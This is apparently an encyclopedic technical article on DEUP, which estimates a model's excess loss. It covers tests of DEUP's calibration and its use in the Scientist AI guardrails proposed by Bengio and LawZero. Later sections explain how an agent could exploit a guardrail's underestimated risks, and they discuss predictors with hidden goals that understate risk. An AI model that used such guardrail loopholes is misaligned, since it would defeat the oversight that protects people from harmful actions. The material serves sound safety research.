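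The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It falls sharply when the reported standard deviation is too small for the error. For example, an error of 5 scores about −13.4 with a standard deviation of 1, and about −3.0 with a standard deviation of 5. Multiplying all of the ensemble's standard deviations by a constant chosen on validation data might therefore have closed much of the gap in log-likelihood. This rescaling would not have changed the correlations, which are better evidence that DEUP learned where the errors were.

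DEUP's intervals were still far too narrow, with 36.1% coverage. If the errors were Gaussian and every interval was too narrow by the same factor, DEUP's standard deviations would be a little under half the correct size, and the ensemble's would be about a seventh of it.

The coverage comparison also favours DEUP, because its error predictor learned the total error, including noise, while the ensemble's intervals came only from disagreement between networks. Intervals that leave out noise should cover less than 68% of outcomes. For example, if the noise is Gaussian with variance 4 and the prediction is off from the true mean by 1, a perfect estimate of excess loss gives an interval of ±1, which contains the outcome only 34% of the time.

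So this experiment tested DEUP's predictions of total error. Subtracting noise would have lowered the coverage further, even if the subtraction had been correct.

### Abstaining when better knowledge would help

A reject-option predictor can abstain from making a prediction, and the standard version does so when the expected loss is too high. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining when the expected excess loss is higher than a fixed penalty δ. They prove that this rule is optimal if the penalty is the excess loss for predicting and δ for abstaining, since it picks the option with the lower expected penalty at each input.

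In their example, the true mean is 0.5x + 1, the inputs cluster around zero, and the noise variance is

0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)²

A Bayesian model fits a straight line to ten examples. At x = 0, in the middle of the data, the noise is 2.66, so a predictor that abstains whenever expected loss exceeds 2 would abstain there however much data it had. A predictor that abstains when excess loss exceeds 1 predicts near the data and abstains further out, where a small error in the slope causes a large error in the prediction.

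Which rule is better depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a hospital sends declined scans to a specialist, it makes sense to decline those that the specialist could read better than the model. Referring a scan that nobody can interpret only wastes the specialist's time. But if abstaining means cancelling a risky operation, the total risk matters, including the part due to noise.

Franc and Paplham calculate excess loss from the posterior, so they have to assume that the model class contains the truth. DEUP's u(x) could replace their estimate in the same rule without that assumption, but only if the noise estimate is accurate.

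Paplhám and colleagues extend the theory to predictors that have to limit both expected loss and excess loss. They prove that the best score is

(1 − λ) × noise + λ × excess loss

with λ between ½ and 1. At ½ it ranks inputs by expected loss, and at 1 by excess loss. Noise therefore never gets more weight than excess loss.

### Measuring regret with many labels

To measure excess loss on real data, Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled, and treated the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution. They tested 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, eight smaller image collections (including plankton and tree species) and APPA-REAL, which contains several guesses of the age of each person pictured. They then compared how different tests ranked the methods:

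| Agreement with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Smaller collections (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, similar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detection, very different images | 0.04 | not separate | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The medians leave out three collections where the regret ranking changed too much between runs. On CIFAR-10H, two runs of the regret test had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random variation alone doesn't explain the test's low agreement with detection and active learning.

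Paplhám and colleagues also used the true excess loss to choose which images to label. On the smaller collections, this was generally about as good as choosing at random, or worse. It beat random choice on APPA-REAL, but standard scores such as the entropy of the forecast generally did better on both APPA-REAL and the smaller collections. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be accurate and still do badly in active learning, as in the earlier outlier example.

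The high agreement with selective prediction suggests that observed error is an adequate substitute for excess loss when the model is far from optimal. On CIFAR-10H, excess loss made up 69% of the typical network's expected loss, so ranking images by either loss gave almost the same order.

This check works less well as the model improves. On one set of tree photographs, the agreement between the two tests was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image, but only 0.25 for networks trained on the full distribution of labels. The better networks had less excess loss, so noise made up more of their remaining error.

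The excess loss also depends on which loss is used. Suppose that 90% of people label an image "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The excess log loss is 0.29, but under a loss that counts only wrong top guesses, the excess is zero. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings of the methods under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

These results depend on treating human labels as the truth, which makes sense if the task is to predict how people label images. They would be less informative if the task were to predict a medical outcome, and the same is true of the second doctor's reading of a scan.

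### Whether methods separate noise from ignorance

An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve, and the paper concluded that these methods had failed to separate noise from ignorance.

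Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may also be correlated, for example if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between true noise and true excess loss was 0.87, so a high correlation between the estimates does not by itself show that they are wrong. The criticism remains plausible on ImageNet, where the earlier paper estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

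The evidence for current methods is weak even where the two quantities clearly differ. On two of the smaller collections, Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best weighted sum of each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The sum typically closed only 4% of the gap between the better single estimate and the optimal result on one collection, and 9% on the other.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* included loss prediction and cited DEUP as an example, but it didn't test the full method. Its loss predictor was an extra output on the main network, trained without a separate validation set, and it didn't subtract noise. Almost every method in the benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the noise in ImageNet's labels, so none is an obvious source for a(x), the noise estimate that DEUP subtracts. For nine of 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet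 had a correlation of 0.5 or less, so DEUP's advantage on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger problems.

The most direct test of DEUP's ranking is still the synthetic benchmark in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. The true values were known, and DEUP was near the bottom.

### What calibration can and cannot check

Most datasets have one label per input, so the regret test isn't available. Calibration is easier to check. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, extends it to models that output a set of forecasts, such as ensembles. Take all inputs that receive the same set of forecasts. Let m be the mean forecast, V the variance of the forecasts, and r the rate at which the event occurs. Then

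average of (forecast − r)² = V + (m − r)²

Hoarau calls the model epistemically calibrated if the left side equals V for every such group, which happens when m = r. A model can be calibrated overall and still fail this test, for example if its forecasts are too high when the networks disagree and too low when they agree.

But a model can also pass while missing all of its excess loss. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives the clear X-rays from the earlier example a 50% chance of needing a cast, and half of those X-rays do need one. Then m = r = 0.5 and V = 0. The model is epistemically calibrated and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, but its excess squared loss is 0.25.

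Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this kind of error grouping loss. It arises when inputs with different true probabilities get the same forecast. Let c be the event's actual rate among inputs with forecast p, and let p\* be the true probability for one input. Under squared loss,

average of (p − p\*)² = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − p\*)²

The left side is the average excess loss. The first term on the right is calibration error and the second is grouping loss. For the clear X-rays, the calibration error is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.25.

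The same issue arises for language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested 45 checkpoints (saved versions of models) and found that recalibrating their forecasts reduced log loss by less than 0.34%. If a model is calibrated, all of its excess log loss is grouping loss, which a calibration test can't detect. This loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the forecast.

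### Estimating excess loss for black-box models

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) estimates grouping loss with only one label per input, as well as the excess loss from decisions based on a model's forecasts. The model can be a black box, because the method needs only inputs, forecasts and observed outcomes.

Papernotes' *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, a machine-written summary, describes a procedure that recalibrates the forecasts on 10% of the data, then fits a regression tree to the remaining errors. The tree divides the inputs into groups of at least 15 where the forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction. The procedure then estimates each group's average error on separate data, because the errors used to choose the groups would make that average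 look too large.

If a group has n cases whose errors have mean r̂ and variance v̂, its estimated grouping loss is

r̂² − v̂ / n

The subtraction removes the part of r̂² due to chance. Suppose 100 people all have a forecast of 0.5 and 64 of them have the outcome. The average error is 0.14, and its square is 0.0196. Subtracting the correction of about 0.0023 leaves 0.0173.

This is the same as multiplying the errors of every pair of different people in the group and averaging the products. DEUP can remove noise this way when it has repeated outcomes at one input, and this method uses similar inputs instead. The result is only a lower bound on the true grouping loss, because errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. Melo and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, under conditions on how the groups shrink. According to Papernotes, in a test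 on weather data with known probabilities, the estimate approached the true value of 0.0041 from below and needed fewer examples than an earlier method.

Excess decision risk is zero if the model's forecast leads to the same decision as the true probability. Suppose either kind of mistake has a loss of 1, so the best decision is "yes" when the probability is above 0.5. If the forecast is 0.4 and the true probability is 0.7, the forecast leads to "no", which is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%, an excess risk of 0.4. If the true probability is 0.45, the forecast is still wrong, but "no" is the best decision, so the excess risk is zero.

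Melo and colleagues applied their estimators to language models answering questions with noisy outcomes. According to Papernotes, they tested 27 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on five prediction tasks based on US census data. Grouping loss was substantial, but lower in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

They also built cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a question to a larger one if its estimated excess decision risk is high. In an income-prediction task with Llama 3 models, Papernotes reports 4% higher accuracy than the 70-billion-parameter model alone, at about 30% of its cost. Sending questions to the larger model when the small one had low confidence didn't work.

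This is good evidence that estimates of excess loss can improve decisions about when to use a stronger model. However, Gollakota and colleagues' theorem implies that one could also use the estimated errors to correct the small model directly, so a corrected small model would be an important baseline.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split to choose a remedy. Recalibrating the forecasts is enough if most of the excess decision risk comes from miscalibration, but the model needs further training if most of it comes from grouping loss.

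### A checking procedure

These steps check a DEUP estimate under squared loss. Each one depends on the steps before it.

1. Set aside test data that neither model has used. Include some whole categories or later time periods that are missing from the training data. If the error predictor's estimates match training losses but are far below test losses, it has probably learned from training-set errors.

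2. Sort the familiar test inputs into groups by e(x), and compare the average predicted loss with the average observed loss in each group. If the observed loss is the same in every group, the error predictor hasn't learned where the errors are. If the observed loss is always larger by the same factor, the ranking may be right but the scale is wrong, which can happen after training on logarithms.

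3. Collect two independent outcomes at some of the test inputs, and compare a(x) with the average of (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If a(x) is too high where the main predictor fits badly, it includes excess loss, and u(x) will be close to zero or negative there. If a(x) is too low, u(x) will stay high at inputs that are merely noisy.

4. Sort the inputs with two outcomes by u(x), and average (y₁ − f(x))(y₂ − f(x)) in each group. This gives an unbiased estimate of the group's excess loss. If the averages don't rise with u(x), the ranking is wrong. If they rise but differ from u(x), the scale is wrong. When excess loss is small compared with noise, this step needs hundreds of pairs per group.

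5. If repeated outcomes aren't available, divide the inputs into groups using other data, and calculate r̂² − v̂/n from the main predictor's test errors in each group. If this is clearly higher than the average u(x), the estimate is too low. A lower value is inconclusive, because errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the unfamiliar categories or time periods. If the observed losses are much higher than e(x) only there, the error predictor doesn't generalise to new kinds of input. A good detection score doesn't rule this out.

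7. Test the decision that the estimate is meant to support, and compare u(x) with e(x) alone, posterior spread and random choice. If u(x) does no better than e(x), subtracting the noise hasn't helped with that decision. If it passed the earlier steps but does no better than random choice, the decision probably depends on something other than excess loss at a single input, as active learning does.

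## Use in a Scientist AI guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, one of DEUP's authors, later proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). This system would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Its safety would depend partly on estimating how wrong its own predictions are. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing it.

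### A world model and an inference machine

The Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a posterior weight. The prior favours short theories by dividing a theory's starting weight by 1,024 for every 10 extra bits needed to state it. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by estimating the weighted average of the theories' answers.

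Suppose that three theories are plausible, and the question is whether some action will cause harm:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probability of harm | 0 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The average is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.036, or 3.6%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report no risk.

A real question would involve too many theories to list, so the network learns to approximate the average during training, partly from examples simulated with the world model, and can then answer quickly.

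One proposed use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail for another AI, such as an agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, allowing for different plausible interpretations of harm. The guardrail blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2%, it should block the action in the table, but if the network's approximation is poor and it returns 1%, the action goes ahead.

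### Computational uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues discuss two ways limited training can cause such errors. The network may miss a good theory entirely, or it may find the theory but get some details wrong. For the second problem, they suggest estimating the size of the network's error and using that estimate to put a confidence interval around the predicted probability. If the interval is wide, the guardrail should apply a stricter threshold.

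They call this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it even without more real data. It is narrower than excess loss. Suppose the network returns 1%, the exact posterior average is 3.6% and the true probability is 5%. Computational uncertainty covers only the gap between 1% and 3.6%. The rest comes from limited data or an unsuitable prior, and more training on the same data would not remove it. An error predictor trained on real outcomes would learn about the whole gap between 1% and 5%, while one trained against the exact posterior would learn only about the part up to 3.6%.

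The proposal cites work by Angelopoulos and Bates on conformal prediction, not DEUP, for methods of estimating the error. DEUP is one candidate method, but the fact that Bengio co-wrote both the proposal and the DEUP paper doesn't mean he has chosen it.

A guardrail has to check every action before it happens, and a trained error predictor adds only one prediction to each check. An ensemble needs a prediction from every member, and sampling theories from the posterior can take many more. The error predictor can also learn to predict errors that all members of an ensemble share. Most of its computation happens during training, although checks also become slower if it needs separate estimates of density or posterior spread.

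A more recent LawZero paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), leaves the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work. Its directions for further engineering include an explicit estimator of the guardrail's error, which would let the threshold adapt.

### When there is noise to subtract

Estimating the noise is the hardest step in DEUP, and part of the Scientist AI's training would avoid it. Bengio and colleagues propose training objectives whose loss is zero when the network returns the exact probability. GFlowNets, which learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a given score, have such an objective. When the object is a theory, the score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data.

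In the example, the scores of theories 1 and 2 have a ratio of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. If the network generates theory 1 only twice as often as theory 2, a simple loss would be

(log 2.8 − log 2)² ≈ 0.11

The loss falls to zero when the network's ratio reaches 2.8, so all of the loss is reducible. This means a(x) is zero and the error predictor's output needs no correction.

This works only if the scores are right. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may have to estimate how probable the data are under each theory. An error in that estimate changes the target, so the loss can reach zero while the answer is still wrong, as in Q-learning.

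Noise also returns when the targets are random samples. Suppose the inference machine learns from simulations, each of which picks a theory by its weight and then draws an outcome, harm or no harm. A network that returns exactly 3.6% still has an expected log loss of 0.155. However, simulations can easily produce as many outcomes for the same question as necessary. Using the sampled theory's probability as the target, instead of a drawn outcome, also reduces the target's variance from 0.035 to 0.013.

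Noise is harder to estimate for real events because nobody can rerun them. An agent releases a particular program onto the internet once, and harm either follows or doesn't. If the guardrail blocks the release, there is no outcome to observe, so real data accumulate only for actions that looked safe.

### From excess loss to a stricter threshold

Suppose that the network predicts a 1% probability of harm and DEUP estimates an excess log loss of 0.02 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural). If that estimate is exactly right for this action, the true probability p satisfies

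p log( p / 0.01 ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / 0.99 ) = 0.02

The solution is about 3.6%. Excess loss doesn't usually reveal the direction of an error, but here it does. Even if the action were perfectly safe, a prediction of 1% would have an excess loss of only 0.01, so the prediction must be too low. For smaller estimates, either direction is possible:

| Excess log loss | True probability if 1% is too high | True probability if 1% is too low |
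|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.02 | impossible | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | impossible | 8.1% |

A cautious guardrail would use the last column. With a limit of 2%, it would block the action if the estimated excess loss were 0.02. It would allow an action with that estimate only if the predicted probability were below about 0.32%, because a prediction of 0.32% with an excess loss of 0.02 is compatible with a true probability of 2%.

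The example also shows how accurate the estimate would have to be. If the network learns from real or simulated outcomes, the noise at a true probability of 3.6% is about 0.15 nats, nearly eight times the excess loss. Overestimating the noise by 13% would reduce the estimated excess loss to zero, and the guardrail would let the action through.

Measuring such a small excess loss directly takes a lot of data. Even if the noise were known, a value of 0.02 would need more than 7,000 outcomes to be two standard errors above zero. When harms are rare, counting them takes less data. Among 500 similar actions with a predicted risk of 1%, we should expect 5 harms if the prediction is right and 18 if the true risk is 3.6%.

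### An expected error is not a bound

The calculation assumed that the estimate was exact for one action. But an error predictor learns an average over all the actions it can't tell apart, and very different sets of errors can have the same average. Suppose that 100 actions all have a predicted risk of 1% and an estimated excess loss of 0.02. All of them might have a true risk of 3.6%, or the prediction might be exactly right for 99 of them while the last has a true risk of 58% and an excess loss of 2.

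The estimate does limit the group's mean true risk, which can't exceed 3.6% if the mean excess loss is 0.02, and is only 1.6% in the second case. Because excess loss is never negative, at most one action in 100 can have an excess loss of 2 or more, but neither limit identifies which action that is.

Conformal prediction can turn error estimates into intervals that are guaranteed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. According to the DEUP paper, it can be added to an existing model without special training. Suppose developers use a lot of computation to find exact answers to 99 test questions. They divide the size of each of the network's errors by the error DEUP predicted, and the 95th smallest ratio is 3. For a new question of the same kind, an interval extending three times the predicted error on either side of the network's answer will then contain the exact answer at least 95%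 of the time.

The guarantee holds even if DEUP's estimates are poor, though poor estimates tend to make the intervals less useful. But it holds only on average, over questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Coverage may be below 95% for the most dangerous questions, or for questions that someone has picked because the network gets them wrong.

### Agents that search for mistakes

An agent might pick exactly those questions. In the second case above, a randomly chosen action causes harm 1.6% of the time. Suppose the agent considers 100 independently drawn actions and prefers the kind whose risk the guardrail underestimates, perhaps because the dangerous shortcut is also the most profitable. The chance that at least one of the 100 is of that kind is 63%, so the overall probability of harm rises to about 37%, even though the guardrail's predictions and error estimates haven't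 changed.

An agent can exploit the risk estimator's errors without intending to deceive anyone, simply by searching for high reward where high-reward actions also tend to have underestimated risk. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists as an open problem how to make sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

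Training the error predictor on actions that agents have proposed would help it learn about the errors that the agents' searches tend to find. However, an agent that keeps learning can start finding different ones. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using more computation on a suspicious query to generate explanations and new training examples that correct the estimate immediately.

Unfamiliar actions can fool both the network that estimates risk and its error predictor, even without a search for such actions. The error predictor is usually a neural network too, and both might treat a new kind of cyberattack like harmless activity, producing a low risk estimate and a low error estimate. Density and posterior spread could indicate that the action is unlike the training examples, as they did for unfamiliar images. But an action can be dangerous in a new way while having ordinary values for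 every feature that the density model uses.

Contradictory questions cause a more unusual failure. A conditional probability is the probability that a claim and a condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and Bengio and colleagues point out that any answer then satisfies the training objective with zero loss. An error predictor trained on such losses would predict no error for a meaningless answer. They propose that the guardrail detect impossible conditions and reject those queries, which is safer than relying on an error estimate.

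### Theories that the network never considers

A network can also have no measured error because it never generates the theory it has got wrong. Suppose it never generates theory 3 in the earlier example. The weights of the other two theories grow to about 0.74 and 0.26, and the average risk falls from 3.6% to about 1%. The ratio between the two remaining weights is still correct, at 2.8, so the loss is zero on every theory the network generates. An error predictor trained on those losses would return zero, although the excess log loss compared with the exact posterior is about 0.02.

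In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio divides the network's errors into three kinds. The network can give the right theories slightly wrong probabilities, include theories that it should have ruled out ("spurious modes"), or leave out theories that deserve a high probability ("missing modes"). A mode is a region of high probability among the possible theories.

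Training errors can measure the first kind, and Bengio suggests using them to build confidence intervals. They can also expose spurious modes, because sampling from the network produces the bad theories and developers can check them against data. But sampling doesn't reveal missing modes, which Bengio considers the serious danger, because the network gives them almost no probability.

He is less worried about spurious modes, because they would only make the system too cautious. That is true of the rule he has in mind, which rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts serious harm. But in a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, a spurious theory that predicts no harm would take weight from the others and lower the estimated risk.

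Bengio suggests two remedies for missing modes. One is to train on theories from a second, more exploratory generator as well as the network's own. The other is to ensure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have also missed. Both would give an error predictor more to learn from. Developers could also hide some known theories during training, as the CIFAR-10 experiment holds out two classes, then measure how much the network's answers change when they restore those theories. This would show how much a typical omission affects the answers, but the theories that nobody has thought of may not be typical.

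Real outcomes can reveal that a theory is missing even if no one has thought of it. If theory 3 is missing, about 18 of 500 similar actions will cause harm, instead of the predicted 5. Counting outcomes this way is practical for small, frequent harms such as software failures, but waiting for catastrophes to happen would defeat the purpose of the guardrail.

### Bounds from a Bayesian oracle

Another part of Bengio's research replaces the average with an upper bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, considers a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can understate the risk if the correct theory has little weight, but the true risk can't be higher than the highest risk that any of the theories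 predicts. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the paper's bounds take account of their posterior weights.

The simplest result applies to examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction. After enough data, the prediction it uses is at least as high as the true theory's. For the three theories above, the products are 0, 0.01 and 0.026, so the guardrail would report theory 3's prediction of 52%, compared with a posterior-weighted average of 3.6%.

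An agent's data are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The highest risk among those kept is a valid bound at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

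If δ and the true theory's prior weight are both 0.1, α must be below 0.01. Theory 3 has 0.05 of the total, so it stays in and the bound is again 52%. If α were 0.1, theory 3 would drop out and the reported risk would be 4%, but the guarantee would no longer apply. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so nobody can be sure which values of α are small enough.

These guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. Each action gave a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. The agent didn't know how rewards depended on the actions' features, but there were only 1,024 possible rules, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Each setting was tested over 10,000 games.

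With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew each action's true risk let many explosions happen when it allowed risks of up to 10%, because small risks add up over repeated actions. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

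These bounds account for uncertainty about which theory is right, but they assume that the posterior weights are exact and that the true theory is among those considered. DEUP needs neither assumption and estimates how far a particular network's answers are from its target, but it gives an expected error without a guarantee. Bengio lists the effect of approximation error on the bounds as an open question, and error estimates could help by showing where the calculated weights are unreliable. Neither method helps if a dangerous theory is missing. For example, if theory 3 never appears, the guardrail can find a risk of at most 4%.

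### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that training a Scientist AI is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* mainly addresses the risk of a predictor that acquires hidden goals and underestimates risks to reach them. A central requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. The predictor learns only to match the exact posterior for a fixed dataset.

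The argument covers harms that need many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve a dangerous reply 100 times for each user, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of possible predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

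The theorem compares predictors that have about the same training loss:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues support this with informal arguments because neither number can be calculated in practice.

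They separately assume that, with enough training, the predictor's answers approach the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in use, so confident mistakes become rare. For example, with their caution level set to 2%, a confident mistake is a predicted risk below 1% when the exact posterior gives more than 2%. But after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still make confident mistakes on some questions. If an agent chooses the questions, the assumption has to hold for the ones it seeks out.

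They also show how to use a known bound on the predictor's error. If the predictor is within a margin d of the exact posterior, the guardrail can enforce a limit of 2% by accepting only predictions below 2% − d. The margin has to hold, with high probability, across a whole family of questions. DEUP could replace it with an error estimate for each question, so that the guardrail could be less strict about easy questions than about difficult ones. A step like the conformal one above would still have to convert the expected error into a margin.

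The guardrail in this paper compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the predicted probability if it withholds the answer. The score is the increase in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), when the answer is released. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.5% without the answer. A predicted risk of 1% with the answer gives a score of 0.7, and 3.6% gives 2.0. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would release the answer in the first case and withhold it in the second. An error that halves the odds in both predictions cancels out of the score, so an error predictor for this guardrail should learn the error in the score rather than the error in either probability alone.

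LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, says that its case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The argument from coordination doesn't help when a guardrail wrongly approves a single catastrophic action, because that involves one mistake rather than 10,000.

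An error estimate such as DEUP's is meant for single mistakes, which matter even more if the guardrail checks an agent. The predictor's mistakes may be honest and unrelated, but an agent that finds several of them could combine them into a plan. The agent would then supply the coordination that LawZero's argument treats as very unlikely within the predictor.
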